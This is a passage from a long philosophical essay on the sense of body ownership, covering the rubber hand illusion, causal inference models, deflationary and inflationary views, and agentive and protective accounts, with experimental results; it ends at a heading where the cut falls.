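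The Granada result fits the idea that the brain had begun to treat the two hands as one, since a light on the rubber hand would then be relevant to touch. But the control condition leaves some doubt. The researchers rotated the rubber hand by 180 degrees, so the control differed from the illusion condition in posture as well as in ownership. Aligned hands might share signals more easily even in someone who felt no ownership.

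### Whether the model assumes what it should explain

*Multisensory Soup with Bayesian Croutons*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that models like these do not explain ownership. According to the paper, they require the brain first to infer that the seen and felt signals have one source, and then to identify that source as part of the person's own body. The second step relies on the immunity to error that philosophers attribute to proprioception: whatever a person feels from the inside must be their own. If the inference starts from that assumption, the paper argues, it presupposes ownership and so cannot explain it.

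The paper adds that if people owned whatever they sense through proprioception, the rubber hand illusion would be puzzling, because sight should have little chance to mislead them. This part of the argument is weak, because people can know through proprioception that the felt hand is their own and still have only a vague sense of where it is and what it looks like. Vision is more precise, so once the brain infers that there is only one hand, vision largely determines where it seems to be. The model of Samad and colleagues works this way.

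The charge of circularity is more serious, but it has a good reply. The model does depend on touch and proprioception carrying signals from one particular body. This is a fact about how people's nerves are connected, the same fact that makes immunity hold *de facto*. A brain can use this fact without representing it, just as a thermostat can control the temperature of the room its sensor is in without any information about which room that is. The model's prior is about whether the signals come from one hand, and it doesn't have to include the idea of "my hand". An object counts as owned because the brain treats it as the source of signals that normally reach the brain from only one body.

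The reply limits what the model can explain. A person lying in the dark can't see their hand, so the question of whether a seen hand and a felt hand are the same doesn't arise. Yet the hand still feels like their own, or at least doesn't feel like anyone else's. The model explains how ownership extends to a new object and why it sometimes fails to, but in this case it adds nothing to the connections it started from. Those who think that ownership of the felt hand is an experience in its own right will say that the model leaves out the most important part, while those who doubt that there is any such experience will see nothing left to explain.

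*Multisensory Soup with Bayesian Croutons* also claims that the models can be made to fit any result, because a modeller can always add another prior when an experiment doesn't turn out as predicted. The priors cover anatomy, posture, appearance, feelings about touch and more, and it is unclear how information in such different forms could combine.

Samad and colleagues treat the spatial and temporal evidence as independent and multiply their probabilities, and the same could be done with other kinds of evidence. The models are not compatible with every possible result. Two of their predictions, one about looking without touch and one about visual noise, were broadly right even though most researchers would have expected them to fail.

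One prediction of these models has failed. If the brain weighs each sense by its precision, people with a more accurate sense of limb position should be less susceptible to the illusion. Litwin and colleagues had found no sign of this in an earlier study. In an extended version of the model, this was because rich, well-matched touch makes proprioception almost irrelevant. To test this, they measured how well people could distinguish small differences in the angle of their elbow, and compared the results with the strength of the illusion with and without touch. Accuracy made no difference in either condition.

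This episode supports both sides. The model was definite enough to be wrong, which a vague account never is, but its defenders first responded to the earlier failure by adding something to it. Samad and colleagues did much the same when their participants showed some drift after asynchronous stroking. They suggested two explanations, either of which could be true but neither of which was in the model: a constant delay still leaves the seen and felt strokes perfectly correlated, or the brain had gradually adjusted to the delay.

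In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma used the values estimated from each person's ownership judgements to predict the same person's simultaneity judgements, and then did the reverse. The predictions were far better when they kept the noise values but re-estimated the prior for the new task. A different prior is reasonable if the two tasks are about different things, but it means that the prior, which separates ownership from simultaneity, is estimated from the same answers it is supposed to explain. A stronger test would estimate a person's prior from their ownership judgements with one object or posture, then predict how it should change with another before collecting the new judgements.

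## Whether owning a body has a feeling of its own

Causal inference models assume that the hands a person feels are their own. Philosophers disagree about what this ownership consists in. Suppose someone in bed feels the weight of a blanket on one hand and an itch on the other. Some hold that once the person feels these sensations and where they are, there is nothing more to feel. Others hold that the hands also feel like the person's own, and that this is a further part of the experience. José Luis Bermúdez called the first position deflationary and the second inflationary. Most of the literature has kept his labels, although they fit some views badly.

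### Nothing beyond the sensation and its place

Mike Martin developed the best-known deflationary account in the 1990s. As Serrahima explains in *The Bounded Body*, the account is easiest to follow for touch. Someone who runs a fingertip along the edge of a table feels the roughness of the wood, but can also, with a little effort, attend to the pressure on the fingertip. Through this pressure, they feel where their body stops and other things begin. Martin contrasts this with sight, because the things people see lie within their visual field, while the things they touch press from outside on the region in which they have feeling. Feeling a touch therefore includes an awareness that space continues beyond that region.

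Martin thinks the same is true of all bodily sensations. Someone who raises both hands above their head with their eyes closed is aware of the gap between the hands but feels nothing in it. The body seems to extend at least as far as any sensation one feels, such as an itch on the neck. Martin thinks the sense of ownership is nothing more than feeling sensations within the boundaries of one's own body in this way.

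Martin also argues against treating ownership as an extra quality on top of a sensation and its location, and de Vignemont (2013) quotes his argument in *The mark of bodily ownership*. If ownership were such a quality, some sensations should be able to lack it, or to have its opposite, as cold is the opposite of warmth. A person could then feel a pain in an ankle that did not feel like part of their own body. Martin says that "we can make no sense of either possibility".

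Bermúdez also relies on the felt space of the body. He says that people feel bodily events inside a bounded, body-shaped volume, and feel where each event is relative to how the rest of the body is arranged. He adds what he calls "fairly obvious judgments about the body", and the word "mine" belongs to these judgements. Gallagher (2017), in *Self-defense*, points out that this is not quite Martin's view. Martin takes the felt location to be itself a sense of ownership, whereas Bermúdez thinks people have the sensations and make the judgements with no feeling of ownership in between.

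Bermúdez's main argument adapts one that Elizabeth Anscombe made in 1962. She argued that people do not work out the position of their limbs from sensations, because a sensation can be evidence of something only if one can describe the sensation without mentioning that thing. A lift that starts to descend produces an odd feeling in the stomach. A passenger can describe that feeling without mentioning the lift, so it could be evidence that the lift is going down. But people seem able to describe the feeling of having crossed legs only by saying that their legs feel crossed. Bermúdez thinks that someone who tries to describe the feeling that a hand is theirs can likewise only repeat the judgement that the feeling was supposed to support.

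De Vignemont makes two replies. The first is that Anscombe accepted that sensations accompany posture, such as pressure or a tingle, and denied only that people know their posture by means of them. So the argument shows at most that people don't rely on a feeling of ownership to know which hand is theirs, and the feeling could still exist. The second is that a feeling is separately describable if someone can have it while correctly judging that things are otherwise. Participants in the rubber hand illusion seem to do this, because they report that the hand feels like theirs and know that it isn't. Bermúdez (2015), in *Bodily ownership, bodily awareness and knowledge without observation*, was not persuaded and restated his case. The first reply seems right, but a feeling that plays no part in knowing whose hand it is would be much less important than its defenders usually suppose. The second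 depends on what participants mean when they say that the hand felt like theirs.

### Why a boundary may not be enough

Serrahima raises a different problem for Martin, which is to explain why a person pressing a fingertip on a table takes the finger, and not the table, to be their own. Saying that they feel the finger's side of the boundary as their own assumes what the account was meant to explain. Awareness of a boundary can't be the explanation either, since sight also involves such awareness. People looking at a room are aware that it continues behind them, out of view, but they do not conclude that everything in view is part of their body.

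An obvious difference between the two cases is that a person can turn round and see what is behind them, but cannot extend their sense of touch into the table. Serrahima finds this difference promising, but notes that the boundary would then no longer explain ownership. The special way people are aware of their bodies would explain it instead, and the boundary would only mark how far that awareness reaches.

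De Vignemont had tried to fill this gap herself. In *Habeas Corpus* (de Vignemont, 2007), she proposed that bodily sensations feel located because the brain places them on the body schema, a map of the body that it uses to control movement. Serrahima replies that a map can be a map of my body without representing the body as mine. She borrows Jérôme Dokic's distinction between the fact of ownership, that people's bodily senses are connected only to their own bodies, and the sense of ownership, their awareness of a body as theirs. The fact of ownership was enough to defend causal inference models against the charge of circularity, but it supports Martin's account less, because he is describing what people experience.

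A deflationist could answer that there is no gap to fill, because people feel only one body from the inside and so nothing in the experience has to pick it out from others. They learn to say "my leg hurts" where "this leg hurts" would have done just as well. This position is consistent and fits the point that people know their crossed legs are theirs without first identifying them as their own. However, it makes "my" a matter of language or thought, so it is closer to Bermúdez's view than to Martin's.

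### Mineness in the phenomenological tradition

Bermúdez counts phenomenologists among his opponents because they often write about "mineness", but Gallagher thinks he has misunderstood them. On their view, every ordinary conscious experience includes an awareness, prior to reflection, that it is one's own. Gallagher and Dan Zahavi describe mineness as part of how an experience is given to someone, and say that it "is not a quality like being scarlet, sour or soft". If this is what phenomenologists mean, they agree with Martin that ownership is not an additional feeling.

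Gallagher treats Barry Dainton's criticism of Zahavi in the same way. Dainton argues that if one took away all of a person's perceptions, thoughts, moods, memories and bodily sensations, nothing would be left, so there is no separate experience of mineness. Gallagher accepts this, because he never expected anything to remain.

This works well against Dainton, and it brings Gallagher's view close to Martin's. It works less well against Bermúdez, who does not think that people experience ownership before they judge it. Bermúdez has written that there is "a phenomenology of ownership", but Gallagher can make sense of this only by taking it to mean an experience that the judgement produces. So Gallagher and Bermúdez still disagree about whether someone who isn't thinking about their body has a sense of ownership.

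Other critics object that people lose all awareness of themselves in a meditative trance or at the height of a sporting performance. Gallagher replies that it would then be hard to see how they could later report the experience as theirs. He adds that studies of athletes, dancers and musicians have found some self-awareness even in deep absorption. The second reply is stronger, because people might attribute an experience to themselves only when they look back on it.

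Moving from experiences to limbs raises a further difficulty. Patients who deny that an arm is theirs can still feel pain in it, and de Vignemont cites one who wanted his wife to put the arm in a cupboard for a few hours to give him some relief. He took the pain to be his own, but not the arm. Serrahima (2025), in *Self-consciousness, Ψ and Φ*, uses separate terms for the ownership of mental states and the ownership of a body, although she wants a theory that covers both. The phenomenologists' claim is most plausible for mental states, since it is hard to imagine a pain that seems to be nobody's. To extend it to the body, Gallagher points out that someone who wants to pick up a hammer does not first have to look for their hands. But this suggests that ownership of a hand has more to do with control than with the way all experiences belong to someone.

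### A further quality

Christopher Peacocke offers a useful way to say where the two sides disagree. He distinguishes three degrees of self-representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a bent leg:

- At degree 0, a creature has an experience with the content *this leg is bent*. Nothing in the experience refers to the creature.
- At degree 1, the experience itself has the content *my leg is bent*, although the creature may have no concept of itself.
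- At degree 2, the creature can think that its leg is bent, using a concept of itself.

Those who think "mine" enters only through judgement can go straight from degree 0 to degree 2. Peacocke thinks that people ordinarily experience their hands as their own before they make any judgement, which places ownership at degree 1. His evidence is the rubber hand illusion, in which participants continue to experience the rubber hand as theirs even though they reject the judgement that it is. On his view, "mine" is part of what the experience represents, not a raw sensation, and de Vignemont says much the same about the view she defended in 2013.

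Alexandre Billon goes further, according to Serrahima, and holds that bodily experience includes a dedicated quality of mineness that no other aspect of the experience can explain. Much of his case rests on depersonalization, a condition in which people feel estranged from their bodies while knowing that the bodies are theirs. *Depersonalization and the sense of bodily ownership* emphasizes that they also feel estranged from their actions, their thoughts and themselves. If a single loss explains all of this, that loss is unlikely to be specific to touch or posture.

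Most recent accounts reject this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. De Vignemont is now among its critics. In *Mind the body (4) What kind of first-personal content?*, she argues that it presupposes what it should explain, since saying that a hand feels like a person's own does little to explain how they come to judge that it is theirs. Defenders of mineness can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. De Vignemont agrees that they might have to stop at mineness, but only after every other attempt has failed.

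### The argument from contrast

The main argument for a feeling of ownership uses a method that Susanna Siegel devised for vision. *Mind the body (2) A phenomenal contrast for bodily ownership* gives her example of someone who becomes an expert at spotting pine trees. If the trees now look different, although their colours and outlines are the same as before, perhaps the expert sees not only colours and outlines but also that these are pines. Applied to ownership, the argument goes as follows:

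1. There are pairs of cases in which people have the same bodily sensations in a limb or object, but experience it as their own in only one of the two.
2. The two cases feel different. The difference is not only in what people believe.
3. Since the sensations are the same, something else must account for the felt difference.
4. The best explanation is that one case includes a feeling of ownership, which the other lacks.

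De Vignemont first considers tools in her search for two cases with the same sensations. Someone cutting a steak can feel the resistance of the meat in the knife, but does not experience the knife as part of their body. She argues that people really feel these sensations in the tool. When people cross their hands and close their eyes, they find it hard to tell which hand was touched first. They have the same difficulty telling which of two crossed sticks vibrated first, even when the hands holding them are uncrossed. The example is awkward for Martin, who agrees that sensations in tools are of the same type as sensations in the body. But the match with a finger is only partial, because people feel pressure and vibration in a knife but no pain, warmth or itching.

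In the rubber hand illusion, the strokes are equally strong whether or not they coincide, but people feel them in different places. A deflationist can therefore explain the contrast by where people feel the touch. Once the touch seems to be on the rubber hand, that hand seems to lie within the body's boundaries. But participants in the balloon experiment tended to report touch on the balloon and no ownership of it, so feeling touch on an object does not seem to be enough for a sense of owning it.

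Patients who disown a limb but still have feeling in it would make a better comparison. De Vignemont cites two who could report touches on the disowned hand with perfect accuracy. In *Body Meets Self* (de Vignemont, Millière and Serrahima, 2020), her interviewers object that such patients usually have too many other impairments to be compared directly with healthy people. De Vignemont prefers the case of Ian Waterman, who lost touch and proprioception through nerve damage but still felt pain and temperature. At first his body did not feel like his own, but later it did. Because this compares two stages in the life of one man with no brain damage, it is about as close a comparison as anyone has found. However, Waterman had also learned in the meantime to control his movements by sight. De Vignemont thinks that regaining control restored his sense of ownership, but it could equally be that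 only the feeling of control had returned.

### A feeling or a belief

Even if the sensations match, the argument requires the two cases to feel different, and the evidence from patients is weaker than it looks. To support her claim that the patients' sensations are normal, de Vignemont notes that they report no difference between touch on the disowned hand and touch on the other one. But if the two hands feel the same when touched, perhaps the patients only have different beliefs about them, and a closer match between the experiences leaves less reason to think that a feeling is missing.

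De Vignemont replies that delusions of this kind probably start from an abnormal experience, which the patient then fails to reason about correctly. She also points to depersonalization, in which people report feeling that their bodies are not theirs but do not believe it. This shows that a sense of estrangement can exist without a delusion, but not that the patients with delusions have it too.

People who experience the rubber hand illusion don't believe the rubber hand is theirs, and they agree only weakly that it feels like theirs. De Vignemont cites a study of 131 people in which the average ownership rating was +0.4 after synchronous stroking and −1.2 after asynchronous stroking. Adrian Alsmith has suggested that participants imagine the hand is theirs. If so, their answers would be sincere but would not describe any feeling in the hand.

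De Vignemont answers that the statements are about how things seemed, and that people who report the illusion also misjudge the position of their hand and react when someone threatens the rubber one. The misjudgment is weak evidence now that researchers have found this drift without ownership. The reaction to threat is better evidence, though it could come from a protective response with no feeling of its own. De Vignemont suggests that the ratings are low because the feeling of ownership is faint, since people rarely notice their bodies. Someone typing, for example, pays attention to the text and barely feels the keys. This is a fair point about bodily awareness, but it makes the view hard to test, because people would say much the same if there were no feeling of ownership.

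### A missing feeling or an added one

Even if disowning a limb feels different from owning it, this does not show that ownership has a feeling, because the difference could be a feeling that patients have and healthy people lack. Monima Chadha argues that people normally have no feeling of ownership, and that patients have an unusual feeling that the hand is *not* theirs. Patients' descriptions do not settle whether they have this unusual feeling or lack a normal one. De Vignemont's interviewers point out that many patients call the limb "alien" or "strange", which fits Chadha's view, but that words such as "dead" and "rotten" are compatible with either.

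De Vignemont gives two reasons for preferring a missing feeling to an added one. First, the absence of an obvious feeling of ownership in daily life proves little, because we stop noticing what is familiar. Second, she argues that Chadha's view is less simple than it seems, since many philosophers already doubt that a bodily experience can represent something as complicated as *mine*, and *not mine* is no simpler. This second reason is good against the claim that patients' experiences literally represent the limb as someone else's. It is less effective if the added feeling is only one of strangeness, because a familiar street can feel strange without the experience representing it as a different street.

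Estrangement can't explain the rubber hand illusion, though. People who watch a rubber hand being stroked out of time with their own aren't estranged from it, since it never seemed to be theirs. Synchronous stroking must therefore add something. So a sceptic needs two explanations, such as relocated touch for the illusion and estrangement for the patients, while de Vignemont needs only one. She relies on this advantage, saying that no single case is enough to establish a feeling of ownership but that such a feeling easily explains the whole range. The advantage is real but modest, because relocated touch and estrangement both occur anyway.

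The argument also does very little to show what kind of feeling it is. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that people agree much more easily on whether there is a contrast than on what it consists in. De Vignemont uses the same method in *What Phenomenal Contrast for Bodily Ownership?* (2020) to argue against mineness. She also rejects explanations in terms of sensation, thought and agency, and concludes that the difference is an affective awareness of how much the body matters for survival.

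In *The feeling of bodily ownership* (2019), Adam Bradley distinguishes two feelings. Minimal ownership is the first-personal character of all bodily awareness, and affective ownership is the concern that people feel for their bodies. He uses the distinction to explain why patients with ownership disorders have such mixed symptoms. A patient might lose affective ownership but keep minimal ownership. If so, Martin could still be right that every felt sensation seems to be in one's own body, and the contrast cases would show only a loss of concern.

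### What each view leaves for a functional specification

If Martin or Bermúdez is right, felt mineness should be removed from the list of seven features. Most of the remaining features look suitable for a functional specification. Binding, boundary and relocation cover much of what Martin and Bermúdez say about felt space, and self-attribution covers the judgement of ownership. But both accounts explain ownership by bodily sensations such as pressure, itches and pain, and neither explains how anyone comes to feel these sensations.

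A deflationary view of ownership need not be functionalist. A machine might register contact at its fingertips and place each signal correctly on a map of its body, but feel nothing. On Martin's account it would have no sense of ownership, because it would have no sensations to feel within its boundaries. Millière and Serrahima make a similar point about a self-driving car, which represents obstacles as ahead or to the left of itself but seems to have no first-person perspective on them. The deflationary view does make the problem smaller, because anyone who specified touch and pain functionally would not also have to account for a separate feeling of mineness.

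On the opposing view, there is more to specify, perhaps including something that no functional specification can capture. We can call the first six features *functional ownership* and felt mineness *phenomenal ownership*. A system might treat seen and felt touches as coming from one hand, reject wooden blocks as hands, mislocate its hand in the illusion, use the hand, guard it, and say that it is its own. None of this seems to guarantee that the hand *feels* like its own. If a system could have functional ownership without phenomenal ownership, a functional specification would leave out part of what ownership is. Ned Block and others have used this form of argument, called the "absent qualia" argument, against functionalism about the mind in general.

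The system in this argument could lack mineness because it has no feelings at all. This possibility raises the general problem of consciousness, which Martin faces as much as Billon does. Or the system could feel touch, warmth and pain exactly as people do and lack only the feeling that the hand is its own. Only this second possibility requires mineness to be a separate feeling.

Functionalists can point out that no known case is like this. Patients who disown an arm say so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they show no increase in arousal when they see the disowned hand under threat. People with depersonalization believe that their bodies are their own but complain that they don't feel that way. In each case, the supposed loss of mineness affects what the person says or does, so a sufficiently detailed functional specification would include it. Defenders of the argument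 can accept this, since they claim only that a system without the feeling is possible, but they can't use these patients as examples of such a system.

Sydney Shoemaker's reply to the general argument is more damaging here. If a feeling could disappear while everything functional stayed the same, a person who lost it would still believe they had it, because the belief has its own functional role. The belief would then be no evidence of the feeling. Many philosophers answer that people know they are in pain simply by being in pain, and don't need evidence. This is much harder to say of mineness, because thoughtful people have looked for it in their own experience and disagreed about whether it is there, and de Vignemont concedes that there would be no dispute if it were vivid. Those who believe in mineness therefore rely heavily on reports and contrast cases, which the absent-feeling argument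 makes irrelevant as evidence.

Functionalists could also say that the list of six features is too short. In the rubber hand illusion, something inclines participants to judge that the hand is theirs, even after they have rejected that judgement. This is a functional role and could be added to the list. De Vignemont suggests something similar when she asks what a creature at Peacocke's degree 1 can do that a creature at degree 0 cannot. She lists three abilities: finding the boundary of the body, giving value to what lies inside it, and referring to itself. She takes the last for granted, so she is explaining how self-awareness extends to the body, not where self-awareness comes from. A believer in mineness will say that even a complete list of abilities leaves out how owning a hand feels. That disagreement is about functionalism as a whole, and facts about ownership are unlikely to resolve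 it.

Another way to resist the argument is to hold that mineness only seems to be a feeling. According to Gallagher, Bermúdez regards the sense of ownership as a philosophical fiction. Someone who agrees has to explain why people find the fiction so natural. Perhaps people judge "this is mine" immediately and without effort whenever they attend to a sensation, so they mistake their readiness to make that judgement for a quality of the hand. If so, a specification that covers the sensations, the judgement and the mistake would be complete.

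People usually object to the claim that a feeling is an illusion by saying that seeming to feel pain is already feeling pain. The objection has less force here, because on this view people really do feel pressure, warmth and pain, and only misdescribe what accompanies them. Depersonalization is a bigger problem. People with the condition insist that they have lost something, but on this view they never had a feeling of ownership to lose. The best response is probably Chadha's, that they have gained a feeling of estrangement and describe it as a loss. People do sometimes describe a new feeling as a loss, but there is no independent evidence that people with depersonalization are doing so.

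### Whether the labels fit

De Vignemont has said that she struggled for years to understand what Bermúdez meant by "inflationary" and "deflationary". In *Body Meets Self*, she says she first thought inflationists believed in a phenomenology of ownership and deflationists denied it. But Bermúdez, a deflationist, has written that "when we experience our bodies we experience them as our own". The issue also could not be whether ownership reduces to something else, because Bermúdez recognized that her theory was reductionist and still called it inflationary.

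She concludes that the labels "inflationist" and "deflationist" can only be about mineness. Bermúdez classed her as an inflationist because of her 2007 paper, but that paper doesn't use the term "mineness" (or "myness", as she usually writes it), and she has since argued against the idea. By this test, she and almost everyone else are deflationists, while Billon is an inflationist, so the distinction does little to describe what the rest of the field disagrees about.

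De Vignemont prefers to ask how much a bodily experience can represent. Conservatives think it represents only simple properties, such as pressure, posture and temperature. Liberals think it can also represent more complex ones, such as the value of the body to the person whose body it is. She therefore calls herself a "liberal deflationist". In *Mind the body (5) A taxonomy of theories of ownership*, she divides the positions more finely:

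| Position | Does owning a body part feel different from not owning it? | What accounts for the awareness of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-realist | No | Unconscious processing that leads directly to a judgement |
| Conservative, reductionist | Yes | Simple bodily features, in which ownership consists |
| Conservative, causal | Yes | Simple bodily features, which cause the awareness of ownership |
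| Liberal, primitivist | Yes | An irreducible feeling of mineness |
| Liberal, non-primitivist | Yes | A feeling of ownership that consists in some other feeling |

This division is more useful than the old one for a functional specification. Only the primitivist has to treat felt mineness as a separate item. On the other realist positions, we would need to specify whatever the felt difference consists in or comes from, which might be a location or an emotion.

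De Vignemont doesn't think her own scheme is finished. Agency theories do not fit it well because, on these theories, there is a feeling of control, which is not a simple property, but ownership has no feeling of its own. She also admits that reductionists and non-primitivists are hard to tell apart, since both explain ownership in terms of something else. She wonders whether she differs from Martin only in emphasizing emotion where he emphasizes space.

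One commenter on the post doubted that anyone could decide between the descriptions, since whatever we call the feeling, it is accurate exactly when the body part belongs to the person who has the feeling. De Vignemont agreed that her description and Billon's make the feeling accurate in the same circumstances, but thought that they lead to different predictions, which she hoped experiments could test. She still rejects Martin's claim that no special quality marks out a limb as one's own, and thinks that an affective quality does.

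## Ownership as the marking of a body to use, protect and keep alive

If a limb feels like one's own because of how much it matters, what makes it matter? A hand is useful for reaching and holding, it can be injured, and it belongs to an organism that has to keep itself warm and fed. Philosophers and scientists have based a view of ownership on each of these facts. On the agentive view, people own what they can act with directly. On the protective view, ownership marks out the body that a creature has to defend. On the living-body view, ownership arises from how the brain senses and regulates the body's internal state.

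These views start from what a body does for a creature, whereas causal inference models start from how the brain interprets its signals. These views therefore apply to the person lying in the dark, whose case the models don't explain. That person can't see their hand, but could still move it and would still pull it away from a flame.

### What a person can act with directly

On the agentive view, stated functionally, a creature owns a body part if it can intentionally move that part without first moving something else, and if information about the part's position feeds into the planning of its movements. The first condition excludes tools. Someone using a computer moves the cursor by moving a finger, but doesn't move the finger by moving anything else.

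Without this condition, the view would count far too many things as owned, including tools. After using a tool, people move differently even in movements they never made with it, so the brain seems to have taken the tool into account when planning movements. People can also tell where something has touched a wooden rod they are holding. But they don't normally experience tools as parts of their bodies.

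Some versions of the view make control part of what ownership is. In another, discussed in de Vignemont's *Mind the body (3) What is the experience of bodily ownership?*, ownership depends on a feeling of control but does not consist in it. She mentions that people with transplanted hands came to experience them as their own when they felt able to control them, not earlier, when sensation returned. This favours some link between control and ownership. Ian Waterman's sense of ownership also came back as he relearned to move. But in both cases people had more time to get used to their bodies as their control improved, which weakens the evidence for a link.

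Experiments can separate ownership from control more cleanly. In 2012, Kalckert and Ehrsson asked participants to put their right hand inside a box with a wooden hand in a latex glove on top. A thin rod connected the two index fingers, so that when participants tapped the hidden finger, the wooden finger tapped too. The experimenter took away control by moving both fingers with the rod while the participant relaxed, and took away ownership by turning the wooden hand 180 degrees, leaving its index finger in the same place. Thirty-two people experienced each combination for three minutes and rated it from −3 to +3.

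| Who moved the finger | Position of the wooden hand | Mean ownership | Mean agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Aligned with the real hand | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Participant | Turned by 180 degrees | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter | Aligned with the real hand | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter | Turned by 180 degrees | −0.91 | −1.50 |

The middle rows matter most because they show that a feeling of control is neither sufficient nor necessary for ownership. Participants felt control over a hand that didn't feel like their own, and felt ownership of a hand they didn't control. Another laboratory found similar results. In *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, Braun, Thorne and colleagues (2014) also varied the hand's position and who produced the movement, and found that reported ownership depended mainly on position.

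Kalckert and Ehrsson found that the sense of agency was slightly stronger when the wooden hand was aligned, and that ratings of agency and ownership correlated only when participants moved the aligned hand themselves. They suggest that controlling one's own body may differ from controlling an external object. A defender of the agentive view might say that ownership consists in the bodily kind of control, but this doesn't explain why participants experienced the aligned hand as their own when the experimenter moved it and they felt no control over it. It also risks circularity, because bodily control is control over a limb that one already experiences as one's own.

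Control might still strengthen ownership that has another source. There is some sign of this in the table, where moving the finger oneself reliably raised the ownership rating from 1.57 to 2.12, though the difference did not appear in proprioceptive drift. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2014), in *The moving rubber hand illusion revisited*, tested this again with 40 new participants and added a condition with ordinary brushstrokes. The median ownership rating was 1.7 when participants moved the finger, 1.3 when the experimenter moved it and 1.7 with brushstrokes. These differences could be due to chance. People who gave high ratings in one condition tended to do so in the others, which suggests that all three produce the same illusion.

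The 2014 study also produced a separation between agency and ownership that it was not designed to produce. When the wooden finger moved half a second late, participants who were tapping still reported agency (median 1.3) but not ownership (median −1.3). Apparently people still feel that they control a hand that lags behind their own, much as they do with a slow computer, but they don't feel that the hand is theirs.

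Other designs do show an effect of control. In *Voluntary self-touch increases body ownership*, participants produced the strokes themselves using a robotic device. In one experiment, they gave higher ownership ratings when they made the movement than when the device moved their arm. *Body ownership and the four-hand illusion* argues that agency can strengthen ownership under suitable conditions, and attributes the conflicting results to differences in design. This seems right, and it fits a view in which control is one of several influences on ownership.

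Correlations between ownership and agency ratings are harder to interpret. In the self-touch experiments, the correlation was 0.60 when participants produced the touch and 0.57 when they did not. Kalckert and Ehrsson found a correlation of 0.54 with ordinary brushstrokes, when participants did nothing. They think that feeling that a hand is one's own creates a weak tendency to feel in control of it. The correlations could also arise because some people agree more readily with any statement about a rubber hand.

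Brain imaging also suggests that ownership and agency are two processes that usually work together. In *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues (2023) scanned 29 people while varying the timing of the movement, its source and the orientation of the hand. This let them separate ownership and agency from simpler effects, such as the difference between active and passive movement. Ownership was associated with activity in premotor, posterior parietal and cerebellar regions, and agency with activity in the dorsal premotor and superior temporal cortex. The two overlapped in one part of the dorsal premotor cortex, and the somatosensory cortex was more active when participants experienced both. Some activity that earlier studies had attributed to agency depended instead on whether the seen and felt movements matched, regardless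 of who produced them.

These experiments rule out the claim that ownership is a feeling of control, but not the claim that it depends on the ability to move a body part. A person can have that ability without using it or feeling in control. People with paralysis who still experience their limbs as their own are a problem for the ability claim too, unless its defenders say that the brain continues to represent those limbs as usable. That reply changes the functional role, which then depends on whether the brain represents a limb as usable, even if the person can no longer move it.

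### What the illusion does to movement

If ownership marks a hand for use, a change in ownership might change how people move. One study had given some physiological reason to expect this. It used magnetic pulses to the brain and found that the rubber hand illusion made the pathway from the motor cortex to the real hand less excitable.

Reader, Trifonova and Ehrsson (2021), in *Little evidence for an effect of the rubber hand illusion on basic movement*, tested whether the illusion affects a very simple action. They stroked the rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand for 30 seconds, then covered the rubber hand. At a tone, participants moved their real index finger sideways as fast as they could, with a motion tracker taped to the nail. In the first experiment, which had 58 usable participants, the finger started moving after 496 milliseconds when the strokes had been synchronous and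 after 502 when they had not. Its top speed was 19.4 cm per second after synchronous strokes and 19.8 after asynchronous ones. There was no reliable difference in this experiment or in a second one with 59 people.

With both groups combined, Reader and colleagues could exclude an effect on top speed larger than 1.77 cm per second, about a tenth of the average. The result was much the same for the 64 people who clearly experienced ownership of the rubber hand, so averaging them with the rest had not hidden an effect.

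One exception in the first experiment was that participants who felt more strongly that their real hand had disappeared tended to move it more slowly (a correlation of −0.27). Reader and colleagues therefore gave the second group six statements about losing the real hand instead of one. None of the six correlated reliably with speed, and the correlation for the original statement was 0.09, in the opposite direction.

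Several experiments have found that ownership illusions alter movements towards a target. But reaching for a target requires an estimate of where the hand is, and experiments that shift what people see of their hands can change their reaches without changing ownership. The errors could therefore come from relocation, the shift in felt position, rather than from ownership. Moving a finger sideways does not require this estimate, because the brain can plan the movement in terms of muscles alone. This would explain why the illusion disturbs aiming but leaves basic movement intact.

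This result counts less against the agentive view than it seems to, because the view gives no reason to expect the finger to slow down. The finger was the participant's own, and the participant could control it directly throughout. An earlier experiment that Reader and colleagues describe is harder for the view to explain. It used altered live video, with touches that did not match what participants saw, to weaken their sense of owning their real hand, yet they moved its fingers as quickly as before. Ownership diminished while direct control stayed the same, which should not happen if ownership consists in direct control.

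One finding slightly supports the view. The second group in the 2021 study also rated whether they could have moved the rubber hand if they had wanted to. They generally said no, but less firmly after synchronous stroking. A faint sense of potential control may be part of the illusion, but there is no evidence that it comes before ownership rather than after.

### The body to defend

Most work on bodily action concerns what people do to the world, such as turning on a light or picking up a mug. De Vignemont thinks this leaves out the other half of bodily action, which is protecting the body. People also step around obstacles, watch their fingers while slicing carrots and pull back a foot when a heavy book is about to fall on it. It doesn't much matter whether the person moves the foot or somebody else pulls it away, as long as it is safe. This is why de Vignemont connects ownership with protection,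 and agency with acting on the world.

She proposes, in what she calls the bodyguard hypothesis, that the brain keeps a map of the body for this purpose, separate from the one it uses for reaching and grasping, and that people experience as their own whatever the map includes. The map's function is to track the body on which the creature's survival depends. Its inputs include sensations that help to fix where the body ends, and its early development probably requires pain. Its outputs are arousal and withdrawal when something threatens a mapped part, priority for defence over other plans, and closer monitoring of the space immediately around the body. This functional role also determines when an experience of ownership is correct. The rubber hand illusion is a mistake because nobody's survival depends on the rubber hand.

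De Vignemont thinks ownership involves more than this role. In *Mind the body (3) What is the experience of bodily ownership?*, she compares the feeling of ownership to the familiarity we feel on meeting a friend after many years. Besides seeing the friend's face, we are aware that this person means something to us, and that awareness comes from a rise in arousal. She thinks that owning a hand is likewise an awareness of its value for our survival. The map explains this awareness but is distinct from it. She points out that many animals withdraw from danger and defend themselves, though it is unclear whether they represent themselves at all.

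A functionalist could adopt the hypothesis without requiring awareness. On this simpler version, owning a limb is having it on the map, and an animal that defends itself in the right way owns its body whatever it feels. The experimental evidence supports this version about as well as the original, since the experiments mostly measure the map's outputs.

### Threats to hands and tables

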